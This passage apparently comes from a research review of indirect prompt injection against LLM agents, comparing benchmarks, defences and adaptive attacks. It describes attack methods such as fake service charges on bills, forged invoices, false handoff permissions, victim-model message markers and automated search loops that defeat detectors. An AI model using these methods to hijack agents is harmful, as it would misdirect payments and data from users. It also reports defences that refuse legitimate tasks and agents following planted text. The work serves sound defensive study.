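| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Knowing the task made no difference when GPT-5 wrote the injections, but it more than tripled the success rate on Qwen3-4B when the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them. Only the stronger model could write one text that works in many sessions, which is harder than writing one for a known session. If this holds more widely, reading a session helps unskilled attackers most, and it may become less useful as attackers get access to better models.

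The result for Qwen3-4B fits value-of-information theory, which says that reading the context doesn't help an attacker if the same text works best in every session. A generic message claiming authority often worked on this model on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such messages, and successful attacks on it tended to build on the user's task. Even so, the informed attacker did no better on average.

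The task-blind attacker still had some information about the test. Some of its practice combinations reappeared there, and it had practised in three of the four settings. In the fourth, a travel agency, its attacks on GPT-5 never succeeded. It seems to have learned what agents in the familiar settings were likely to be doing. That can substitute for reading their sessions only if the attacker can predict the setting.

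Scoring errors may also have put the informed attacker at a disadvantage. The search stopped early when the scoring model classified an injection as successful, but on Qwen3-4B only about half of those classifications were correct. An attacker working on a single case could easily stop at a false success, while a single error mattered less to one that had to score well across 18 cases. A better scoring model might therefore have revealed a benefit from knowing the task.

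### Knowing the model, getting feedback and practising

Other experiments vary knowledge that doesn't come from the victim's session. Some of the effects are larger than ContextLure's gain from reading the session. Chang and colleagues tested the same injections with the victim model's message markers, with other models' markers and with no markers. On AgentDojo, averaged over six open models, the attack succeeded about 32% of the time with the victim's markers, 9% with other models' markers and 5% with none.

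An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can put the markers of many models into one message. Chang and colleagues tested such a message on three models, and it worked better than plain text on all of them. Reading a session might reveal which model the agent uses, but this attack makes that information less useful.

Feedback can matter even more. *IterInject* reports results for 992 InjecAgent cases on the same four models Han and colleagues used in their comparison. The starting text succeeded in only 19 cases. After revisions based on feedback, the attacker succeeded in 635, with the first success coming on the third attempt on average. The starting text was evidently weak, which exaggerates the benefit of feedback, but an attacker who gets several attempts clearly has a large advantage over one who gets only one.

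Practice beforehand can replace some of that feedback. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker the user's instruction and one attempt per case. The attacker had first studied successful and failed attacks on other tools or for other goals. Averaged over three victim models, this preparation raised success by 23.1 points on one benchmark and 28.6 on another, compared with unprepared attacks at the same injection point. The prepared attacker also beat IterInject, which had five attempts per case. The attacker always saw the user's instruction, so the study does not show how much seeing it helped.

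Attackers can see a whole conversation and still fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Contestants saw the whole conversation before writing an attack, knew which harmful action to cause and could try again. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't comparable with ContextLure's, because they count every failed experiment and because an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's reply.

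The contest had no group of blind attackers. However, one template worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could have tailored every message to the conversation, but they often did well with nearly the same text, which suggests that close reading gave them little advantage in many of those scenarios.

### A cleaner comparison

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes the attacker's knowledge of the interaction as a central part of any threat model for prompt injection, but holds that knowledge fixed, with an attacker who always knows the user's task. A cleaner experiment would vary this knowledge while keeping the attacking model, its instructions, the malicious goal and the injection point the same. For each recorded session, the attacker would write one message from each of the following views.

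| What the attacker sees | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| The kind of agent, such as a banking assistant, and practice sessions from other users | How well a prepared blind attacker can guess |
| Another user's session, presented as the victim's | Whether details help when they are specific but false |
| The user's task and the likely steps | The value of knowing the task without watching the run |
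| The arguments of one tool call | The value of controlling a single tool |
| The conversation before the task | The value of the view in ContextLure |
| The whole context, including the system prompt and any markers | The value of controlling a router |

The attacker in the third row has a view similar to that of the attacker in *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), who may know or infer the user's task and the main steps but cannot watch the run or change the injection once the run has started.

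The blind attacker needs a fair chance to prepare. If only the attacker who can read the context gets to polish its messages, the experiment will measure the effect of polishing instead of the effect of reading the context. Damianakis and Psounis compare attacks that use equal amounts of compute, and the same rule would suit this experiment, with the compute used for practice included.

Attackers in these experiments should get only one attempt per session and no response from the victim. In AutoPI, the attacker receives a transcript after each failed attempt that includes the user's request, the tool calls and their results. A blind attacker who received that transcript would become a context-reading attacker by the second attempt.

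The effect of reading may be small, so the experiment needs enough sessions to detect it. Let *d* be the true difference between the reader's and the blind attacker's success rates, and let *q* be the share of sessions in which one succeeds and the other fails. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of sessions needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(q - d^2)}{d^2}$$

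In ContextLure's matched AgentDojo test of the Time-Sensitive style, the two messages had different outcomes in 29 of 74 cases, so *q* was about 0.39. With that value and a difference of 6.6 points, the experiment would need about 700 sessions, which AgentDojo can provide. Each message should also be tested several times, because an agent may respond differently to the same text.

The researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a weaker and a stronger attacking model, since the ETH Zurich results suggest that how much reading the context helps depends on the attacker's skill. They would also need to test at least two defences, one that relies on a session secret, such as random delimiters, and one that doesn't. If reading the earlier conversation helps little against the delimiters but reading the whole context helps a lot, the attacker is probably benefiting from copying the delimiters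 rather than from tailoring the attack to the user's task.

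## Defences tested against injections written for the task in progress

Defences work less well when the user's request leaves more for the agent to find out. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences, reports this after sorting requests into three groups:

- In a fully specified request, the user names the action and every detail, as when changing a postal address to a new one.
- In a parameter-open request, the user names the action but the agent has to look up a detail. "Pay my latest electricity bill" belongs here.
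- In an action-open request, the user leaves even the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

Weng and colleagues call a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads along the way:

$$a_t = \pi(q, C_t)$$

Here *q* is the user's request, *C* is everything the agent has read by step *t*, and *a* is the correct next action. If the user asks to send €80 to a particular account, a defence can work out *a* from *q* alone and refuse any other payment. If the user asks the agent to "pay my latest electricity bill", the defence also needs *C*, and an attacker may have written part of *C*.

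### The electricity bill against three defences

Suppose the genuine bill is for €80 and an attacker can edit the copy the agent reads. The attacker could add the note about a service charge or replace the company's account number with their own.

Delimiters tell the model to treat the bill as data, but the agent still has to act on that data, and a service charge is ordinary on a bill. The model can treat the note as data and still pay the charge. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes this as a general failure, in which many defences judge whether a text looks like an injection when they should judge whether the next action follows from the user's task. Detectors have the same difficulty. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), they performed close to chance on pairs of professional emails that differed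 in one clause.

A tool allow-list, which permits only the tools that the request seems to need, stops neither attack, because both use the payment tool.

One defence is for the agent to fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted. The plan might be to find the latest bill, read it and make one payment using the details in it. Because the plan allows only one payment, an attacker can't add a second. But an attacker can still redirect the payment by changing the account number in the bill, since the agent copies the number from there.

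| Defence | Extra "service charge" payment | Replaced account number |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Depends on whether the model believes the note | Depends on whether the model believes the number |
| Tool allow-list | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Fixed plan with one payment | Stops it | Lets it through |

A fixed plan can also prevent the agent from doing legitimate work. If the bill includes an instruction to confirm a meter reading before paying, the plan has no step for that. For an action-open request, the agent can't write a useful plan until it has read the outside content. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 published defences and judged that 34 could not support context-dependent tasks, because they allow only what the user's prompt authorises.

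### AgentPI and its successor

Wang and colleagues also built AgentPI, a benchmark of context-dependent tasks. It has 200 samples, ten for each combination of five attack types and four settings (banking, travel, office work and Slack). In the first type, the attacker tries to make the agent call the wrong tool. In the second, the attacker changes a value that the agent copies, for example by adding a false correction that raises the cost of a team dinner the user wants to split. The third type fakes a condition, such as the bank balance that decides whether a transfer goes ahead, and the fourth corrupts a calculation. In the fifth, the user has told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, and the attacker adds instructions to it.

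The researchers tested eight defences on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. MELON and Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy, nearly eliminated the wrong-tool attacks and the abuse of delegated instructions. They did much less against false values, false conditions and corrupted calculations, where the agent uses the tool the user expects. It's unclear how much less, because one passage reports no significant improvement over the undefended agent, while another seems to give attack success rates below 50% with a defence and above 70% without one.

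Even the good results need some caution. The published example of a wrong-tool attack contains a blunt order to ignore previous commands, so a defence that stops it may still fail against a subtler injection. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. Progent often refused tasks early, which made the agent faster than it was with no defence.

Weng and colleagues built AgentLure because AgentPI was not publicly available and covered few of the places where an attacker can inject text. AgentLure combines 40 context-dependent tasks across the same four settings with eight attack types each, for a total of 320 samples. Four of the attack types closely resemble AgentPI's and target the choice of tool, the values passed to it, a condition or the agent's reasoning. The other four work through stored memory, an installed skill, a message from another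 agent (a handoff) or a change to a multi-step workflow.

Four people who each used agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the samples, with optional help from AI tools. Each wrote all 80 samples for two attack types, along with scripts to check whether the user's task and the attack had succeeded. Two of the researchers then reviewed every sample and sent 23 back for redesign.

The agent again used GPT-4o-mini. In the results below, clean utility is the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking.

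| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Delimiters | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| Warning not to follow outside instructions | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 18.8% | 75.0% | 22.8% |
| InjecGuard (detector) | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% |
| ACE (plan made from the request) | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% |
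| ToolFilter (tool allow-list) | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT (plan, checklist and masking) | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |

Delimiters didn't help. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with them than without, though the difference is only 19 samples and could be chance.

ToolFilter stopped most attacks, but the agent using it completed only 65% of its tasks when there was no attack. A list of tools based on the request alone can omit one that the agent learns it needs only after reading something. ToolFilter blocked at least one action in a quarter of the tasks without attacks.

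MELON had the lowest attack success rate, but in at least 87% of attacked runs both the attack and the user's task failed. MELON blocks actions that the agent would also take without the user's request, and a model that reads an unpaid bill may well propose paying it. That could explain why MELON interfered with 35% of the clean tasks. These attacks didn't use the adaptive methods that had already broken MELON.

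InjecGuard reduced attack success to 12.8% while clean utility stayed at 90%, a better result than the bill example would suggest. Many of AgentLure's injections probably still looked like injections.

### How ARGUS checks an action

ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues designed, allows the bill to determine the payment but checks which parts of the bill the payment depends on.

1. When the user makes a request, ARGUS extracts three constraints from it in plain language. These set limits on the task but leave open the details that the agent still has to find.
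2. As the agent works, ARGUS keeps a graph that connects each action to the texts the model had in view, and each new text to the action that fetched it.
3. A language model divides each new text into passages and labels them benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that no earlier trusted text supports.
4. Before the agent takes an action that changes something, such as a payment, ARGUS traces every detail of the action back to the passages it came from. If any of them are anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same details.
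5. ARGUS then compares the whole action with the three constraints. If the action fails either check, ARGUS blocks it and gives the agent a hint for another attempt.

The user asked the agent to find the electricity bill, so the €80 and the company's account number count as benign. Nothing else the agent has read supports the service charge, so ARGUS labels that passage anomalous. ARGUS allows the first payment but blocks the second, which depends on that passage.

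A language model makes the judgements in these steps. In the tests it was GPT-4o-mini, which also ran the agent. The labelling step matters most. When the researchers treated every text as a single benign passage, the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 25%, close to the rate with no defence. Removing any one of the other three components raised it to between 7.5% and 11.2%. An attacker who gets a false passage past the labelling step therefore overcomes most of the protection.

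ARGUS had little effect on the agent when nobody was attacking. Clean utility fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, which is two tasks out of 40, and the agent used 24% more tokens. But ARGUS did not help the agent finish the user's task during an attack. Utility under attack was 34.1%, slightly lower than with no defence. ARGUS ranks first on an overall score that combines clean utility with the share of attacks that fail, but leaves out utility under attack.

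### Attackers with the specification and the trace

In their strongest test, Weng and colleagues gave the attackers more information than anyone could get by reading a session. The attackers received ARGUS's full specification, including the prompts for every check, and a record of how it had handled the original version of each sample. The record showed how ARGUS had labelled each passage, where it had traced each detail to and why it had rejected the action. The attackers identified the check that had stopped the original injection and rewrote the text to get past it. They had to keep the same goal and injection point.

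The attack success rate rose from 3.8% (12 samples) to 5.9% (19 samples). Most of the increase came from messages between agents, where the rate rose from 2.5% (one of 40 samples) to 15% (six of 40). These messages normally report what the user wants and what another agent has permission to do, so a false claim of permission doesn't look out of place. No other attack type succeeded more than 7.5% of the time.

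This is good evidence that an attacker can know both the design and the context and still usually fail against ARGUS. But the attackers had little chance to use what they knew. They were the four people who wrote the benchmark, and their stated qualification was extensive experience using agents, not attacking them. Each submitted one final rewrite per sample, which the researchers ran once. The attackers could use AI tools, but no program tried hundreds of variations and learned from the failures.

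The figure for handoffs may also partly reflect the skill of the person who wrote them. Each of the four writers wrote every sample for two attack types and later rewrote their own samples, so one person wrote all 40 handoff attacks. If that person was unusually good at writing attacks, the other attack types could be more dangerous than they appear.

One of the successful attacks used a forged invoice, so the only evidence of where to send the money was the attacker's account number. The payment followed from that evidence, so ARGUS allowed it. Better reasoning about the context wouldn't reliably fix this, because nothing in the context contradicted the invoice. The agent would need a way to check that the invoice was genuine, such as a signature from the company.

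### Tampering with the user's own task

A more recent benchmark, from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), contains only attacks that corrupt the task in progress. The paper counts planted text as a prompt injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, regardless of wording. In one case, a buyer disputes a purchase with evidence that claims $1,074.99, but the platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99. If the attack works, the agent still settles the dispute as the user asked, but pays out too much.

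The benchmark has 90 cases in office work, software development and an online marketplace. In every case, the user's request either settles the decision or names the record or procedure that does, so the agent can find the right answer. Within each case, the researchers varied what the planted text misrepresented and kept its location, the task and the harmful outcome the same. They ran 1,343 of these attacks on each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. The table gives the average attack success rates.

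| What the planted text misrepresents | Example from the refund case | No defence | Detected injections removed | Tool policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should pay the larger sum | 15.0% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| The decision rule | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
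| The meaning of a value | The displayed sum leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| The current facts | The authorised refund is the larger sum | 18.6% | 12.1% | 18.1% |

DRIFT's removal method uses a language model to find and strip out injected text. It worked well when the attacker tried to replace the agent's goal, but much less well when the attacker misstated a fact or the meaning of a value. A false statement about a refund, for example, contains no order for a detector to find. The gap between false facts and false goals was 9.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 14.0). On the two models examined more closely, the method completely removed 78% to 85% of the goal attacks, but only 26% to 34% of the attacks on facts and values.

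Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attacks to avoid a separate detector, whose detection rate for false facts fell from 66% to 32%. But the rewritten false facts succeeded less often against DRIFT's removal method, 9.8% of the time compared with 12.2% for the originals. The rewriting may have made the claims less convincing to the agent.

The tool policy, Progent, barely helped. Across all attacks, including some that combined several kinds of false claim, the success rate fell only from 17.0% to 15.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. A refund of the wrong amount uses the same tool as a correct one, and Progent blocked only 6% to 8% of the corrupted calls the researchers examined.

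Repeating the user's request after each tool result did better, reducing attack success to 10.4% while the agent completed 98.5% of its clean tasks. This may be partly because the requests name the source to trust, so repeating them also repeats that guidance. A request to pay the latest electricity bill gives no such guidance, and the same method lowered clean utility considerably on AgentLure.

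ARGUS cut attack success by about 42% here, from 17.0% to 9.8%, compared with 87% in its designers' tests on AgentLure. The agent completed 78.9% of its clean tasks. Zhang and colleagues adapted each defence to their own agent program and used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict the earlier ones. But the results suggest that ARGUS is less effective when the planted text is an ordinary-looking claim.

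CaMeL, the strictest defence in the comparison, allows sensitive details such as an amount or a recipient to come only from trusted fields. It held attack success to 1.3%, but the agent completed only 13.3% of its clean tasks.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang and Li, 2026) proposes AuthGraph, a defence that also checks where each detail came from. It uses the request alone to work out which sources the user has authorised, so injected text can't influence the answer, and then compares them with the sources the agent used. This should work in the refund case, because the request names the order record as the source of the amount. It would probably not catch a replaced account number inside the electricity bill, since the number would still come from the document the user told the agent to use. Han and colleagues concluded similarly from ContextLure that knowing where information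 came from doesn't establish permission to act on it.

Zhang and colleagues exclude false claims from a source that has authority over the matter, such as an electricity company that overstates its own bill. They call this misinformation, and an agent usually needs independent evidence to detect it. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that when the attacker's task coincides with the user's, prompt injection can become disinformation, which many existing defences do not stop.

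### Fitting the task without reading the session

All these benchmarks show that an injection can succeed by fitting the user's task, but they don't show how much an attacker gains by reading the session. In AgentLure, the same person wrote the task and the attack, so the attacker always knew the task. AgentLure has no matching set of injections by someone who knew less. AgentPI also designs each attack around its task.

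Comparing different benchmarks doesn't solve this, because their tasks and attackers' goals differ too. Attacks on Weng and colleagues' undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 38.1% of the time on AgentDojo and 28.8% on AgentLure, but that difference doesn't show that fitting an attack to the task makes it weaker.

Reusable injections can also work on newer models. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the OpenClaw agent with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts. Most of the 169 attacks came from ten reusable templates. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. There is less evidence on how newer models handle attacks fitted to the task, since AgentPI and AgentLure both relied on GPT-4o-mini. *AgentDyn* (2026), which tests defences on open-ended tasks, describes its own attacks as relatively weak against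 the latest models.

The attackers who received ARGUS's traces saw whole sessions, but they also got the defence's specification and a second chance to write each injection. No group received the specification without the traces, so nobody can tell how much of the two-point increase came from reading the sessions.

In the task-tampering benchmark, the attacker doesn't know the user's exact task. A seller, for instance, knows how the marketplace works and which decisions might lead an agent to read the seller's evidence. Zhang and colleagues paired each attack with a task that involved the targeted decision, so the 17% success rate with no defence applies to an attacker who has correctly guessed that the task would involve that decision.

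If only a quarter of real sessions involved that decision, and the attack did nothing in the rest, it would succeed in about 4% of sessions. An attacker who could read the sessions could use the same text only in those that involved the decision, and succeed in 17% of them. A buyer in a refund dispute doesn't need to read the session, because they already know what the agent is about to decide.

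## Adaptive attacks on published defences

In the strongest test of ARGUS, each attacker could rewrite an injection once. An automated attacker can try hundreds of versions, and most defences tested against such attackers have failed. Many of these tests also let the attacker see part of the session, so they give some idea of what an attacker who can read the full context could do.

### How defences for image classifiers fell

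Researchers learned to distrust static attacks by studying adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke new defences presented at leading conferences. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

An image classifier's gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would shift its output. Attackers could follow the gradient until the label changed, which worked reliably and took little computation. Gradient attacks work less well on text because words can't be changed by small amounts, and skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better. GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune 20 tokens (words or pieces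 of words).

Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks, was one defence that gave image classifiers real protection. It worked when the training program kept generating new attacks against the model as the model changed. Models trained on a fixed set of weak attacks soon failed against other attacks.

### Propose, score, select, update

Most adaptive attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes several texts, scores how each one does against the defended agent, selects the most promising and updates its approach for the next round. In the bill-paying example, an attacker might try eight versions of the service-charge note on a private copy of the agent. If two got the agent to start preparing a second payment, the next eight would build on those two.

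Nasr and colleagues describe four versions of this loop:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to replace. The researchers consider current versions unreliable.
- A reinforcement-learning attack uses the scores to update the attacking model's weights.
- A search attack leaves the attacking model's weights alone and keeps a pool of good texts for it to rewrite. The researchers' version grouped texts by length and diversity and kept the best in each group, so that it would find several different strategies.
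- In human red-teaming, people write the texts, watch what happens and revise them.

Scoring attempts is often the hardest step. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the attacker can't tell which failure came closest. In the search attack, a second model therefore read the agent's output and scored it from 1 to 10. Shi and colleagues found such scores unreliable when the goal was one exact tool call. One of their attacks instead counted the edits needed to turn the agent's output into that call.

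A poorly designed score can also mislead researchers. To test StruQ, a defence that trains a model to resist injections, Nasr and colleagues tried to make the defended model print a certain phrase. The attacking model raised its score by repeating the phrase many times, which revealed little about StruQ.

### Twelve defences and 800 attempts

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defences. Two of these, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Reinforcement-learning attacks beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time.

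The researchers tested most of the prompt-injection defences on 80 AgentDojo cases from the office, Slack and travel settings. The search attack had up to 800 attempts at each case, and a case counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table compares the search attack with AgentDojo's standard injection.

| Defence | Standard injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
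|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The paper reports that the standard injection succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Both rates vary by model. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting stopped almost none of the standard injections, so the search attack had little protection to overcome. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

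GPT-5 Mini shows more clearly how a static test can mislead. The standard injection never worked on it, even without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

Training models to resist injected instructions did little better. The Meta-SecAlign paper had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried, often because the injected text imitated a system message.

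Many of the injections that succeeded against the detectors looked like ordinary office notes, such as a reminder that company policy required a certain file to be deleted after each calendar change. A detector that blocked such notes would also block many harmless ones. Protect AI and PIGuard already reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. The attacker was helped by receiving each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt.

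These success rates don't mean that a single injection would work 90% of the time. Suppose each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 800 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{800} \approx 0.91$$

However, the search attack usually needed far fewer than 800 attempts. In the cases it broke, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13 on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On Meta-SecAlign it was 37. Slowing an attacker down this much doesn't help if they are practising on a private copy of the agent.

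### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest for more than 500 people, with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and a scoring system that favoured short injections. Participants beat every challenge. They found 265 successful injections against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

The search attack also ran on 29 of the contest's scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search attack ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

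Every defended challenge had an undefended counterpart with the same task and model. In 16 of the 24 comparisons not involving MELON, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%.

The defences probably didn't make the agents easier to attack. Each defence was tested on only one pair of tasks, participants chose how often to try each challenge, and some may have reused injections that had worked on the undefended version. Still, there is little sign that these four defences made the challenges harder for people.

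### How much of the session the attackers saw

People in the contest saw the user's task and watched the agent work. In the search attack, the attacking model's instructions included the attacker's goal and the tool calls it was trying to cause, but the paper doesn't specify whether they also included the user's request. After each attempt, the model received the agent's output, which could reveal much of what the user had asked for.

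The published injections show that the attacker had details of the session. In one scenario, the agent has to find out who is taking part in a calendar event. Many of the successful injections mention the participant list, and some claim the agent must send an email to get the full list. Two include the same group email address, apparently from the event. An injection from the Slack setting includes the simulated user's name and the exact names of the agent's tools.

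An attacker who optimises an injection for one scenario, with feedback, learns about part of the session by repeatedly testing against it. These results can't show how much of the success came from this knowledge rather than from the many attempts. Separating the two would have required developing an injection on other sessions and then trying it once on a new one.

### Google's attacks on Gemini

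In a study of Gemini published in May 2025, Shi and colleagues wrote 2,000 conversations of up to ten turns, each containing a different piece of private data, such as a passport number. The attacker developed an injection on some of the conversations, and the researchers tested it on others.

This attacker was mostly blind, but the user's final request, such as summarising the latest email, was always the same within each scenario. The injection therefore had to work across many conversations but for only one request.

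The researchers used three main attacks. Actor-Critic has one model write injections and another suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the harmful tool call more likely. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weaker ones. In every scenario, at least one of the three succeeded more than 70% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to make.

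The researchers then tested eight defences, first with injections developed on the undefended model and then with adaptive injections developed with the defence in place. The adaptive injections did at least as well as the first set in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight comparisons, the defence may have made the score a poor guide for the attacker without making the model much safer. A good test should therefore also include injections developed on the undefended model.

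Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with a safe response. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often the attacks stole a passport number, with no other defence in place.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
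| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Training nearly eliminated the attacks that relied on random tokens, but attacks in ordinary language often still worked. A static test would have suggested that Google had fixed most of the problem, because the success rate on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed for Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%.

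These figures also give an upper bound on how much an attacker could gain by reading the conversation. In the calendar scenario, one injection worked in 94.6% of conversations the attacker had never seen, so reading them could raise the success rate by at most 5.4 percentage points. In the email scenario, reading the conversation could raise TAP's success rate by up to 46 points. The study doesn't show how much of that an attacker would gain.

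Shi and colleagues got surprisingly good results from a simple warning, an instruction not to reveal private information placed after the outside text, near the end of the prompt. In the calendar scenario, it limited adaptive TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But users sometimes want an agent to share private information, and a blanket ban would interfere with that. The tests also left out the extra safeguards in Google's products, and both models are now old.

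### SecPO: training on stronger attacks

Some researchers responded in 2026 by training models against adaptive attackers. Chen and colleagues designed SecPO to address two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign had been trained on simple, fixed injections, and its training method discouraged it from moving too far from the original model, which was easy to attack.

The ideal model would ignore every injection and otherwise behave just like the original. Nobody has such a model, but the researchers could work out how it would respond to their training examples. They had added the injections themselves, so they could remove them and see what the original model did:

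$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here *π* gives the probability of each possible response, and the two *x*'s are the same prompt with and without the injection. SecPO uses these probabilities as its training reference, whereas Meta-SecAlign used the original model's probabilities for the injected prompt.

Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacking model made 240 attempts to find the best injection against the current version of a small Llama model. The researchers then reused these injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. On a separate instruction-following test, a search attack succeeded 93.7% of the time against this model when it was trained with Meta-SecAlign's method. Training on the stronger injections lowered that to 60.9%, and changing the reference as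 well lowered it to 13.3%.

The larger model was trained on a fixed set of attacks, an approach that had failed for image classifiers. It may have worked better here because the attacks were strong to begin with, but most of the improvement came from the new reference.

On AgentDojo, the search attack succeeded in 7 of 80 cases, the 8.8% reported earlier. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%. The agent repeated the user's request during this test, so the result doesn't measure the trained model alone.

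SecPO's attacker knows the user's prompt and data, which a real attacker might not, so this is one of the tests that come closest to modelling a context-reading attacker. It did not compare this attacker with one who lacked that knowledge.

The model also resisted many injections that resembled the user's task. In one example, the user asks for a medical diagnosis and the injected instruction is to give a plausible but wrong one. Fixed attacks of this kind succeeded in 12.3% of 481 cases, compared with 58.8% for the undefended model. These cases came from DTaP-Bench, a benchmark with a wide range of realistic agent tasks. Across all 1,838 DTaP-Bench cases the researchers used, 7.6% of attacks succeeded.

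They also measured 20.8% for GPT-5.5 on this benchmark and cite a published figure of 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models ran in different agent programs, so the figures don't give a reliable ranking. All the attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker might do better against any of the three.

Many of the injections that still worked against SecPO presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also finished the user's task. According to one project file, for example, the tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran extra code. The agent did this and also made the repair the user had asked for.

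### RETA and PIPETTE: training on more varied attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* introduces RETA, which trains an agent to reason about the user's task before each action. The agent must identify anything in the latest tool result meant to divert it, then check that its planned tool calls follow from the user's request alone.

RETA's training attacker sees the agent's context and tries to hijack an undefended copy of the agent. A successful attack earns a higher reward if its strategy is unfamiliar. To measure this, the program keeps a catalogue of earlier strategies and uses another model to rate how well they explain the new attack. Without this extra reward, an attacker can find one trick that works and keep rewording it, so the defender learns to resist only that trick.

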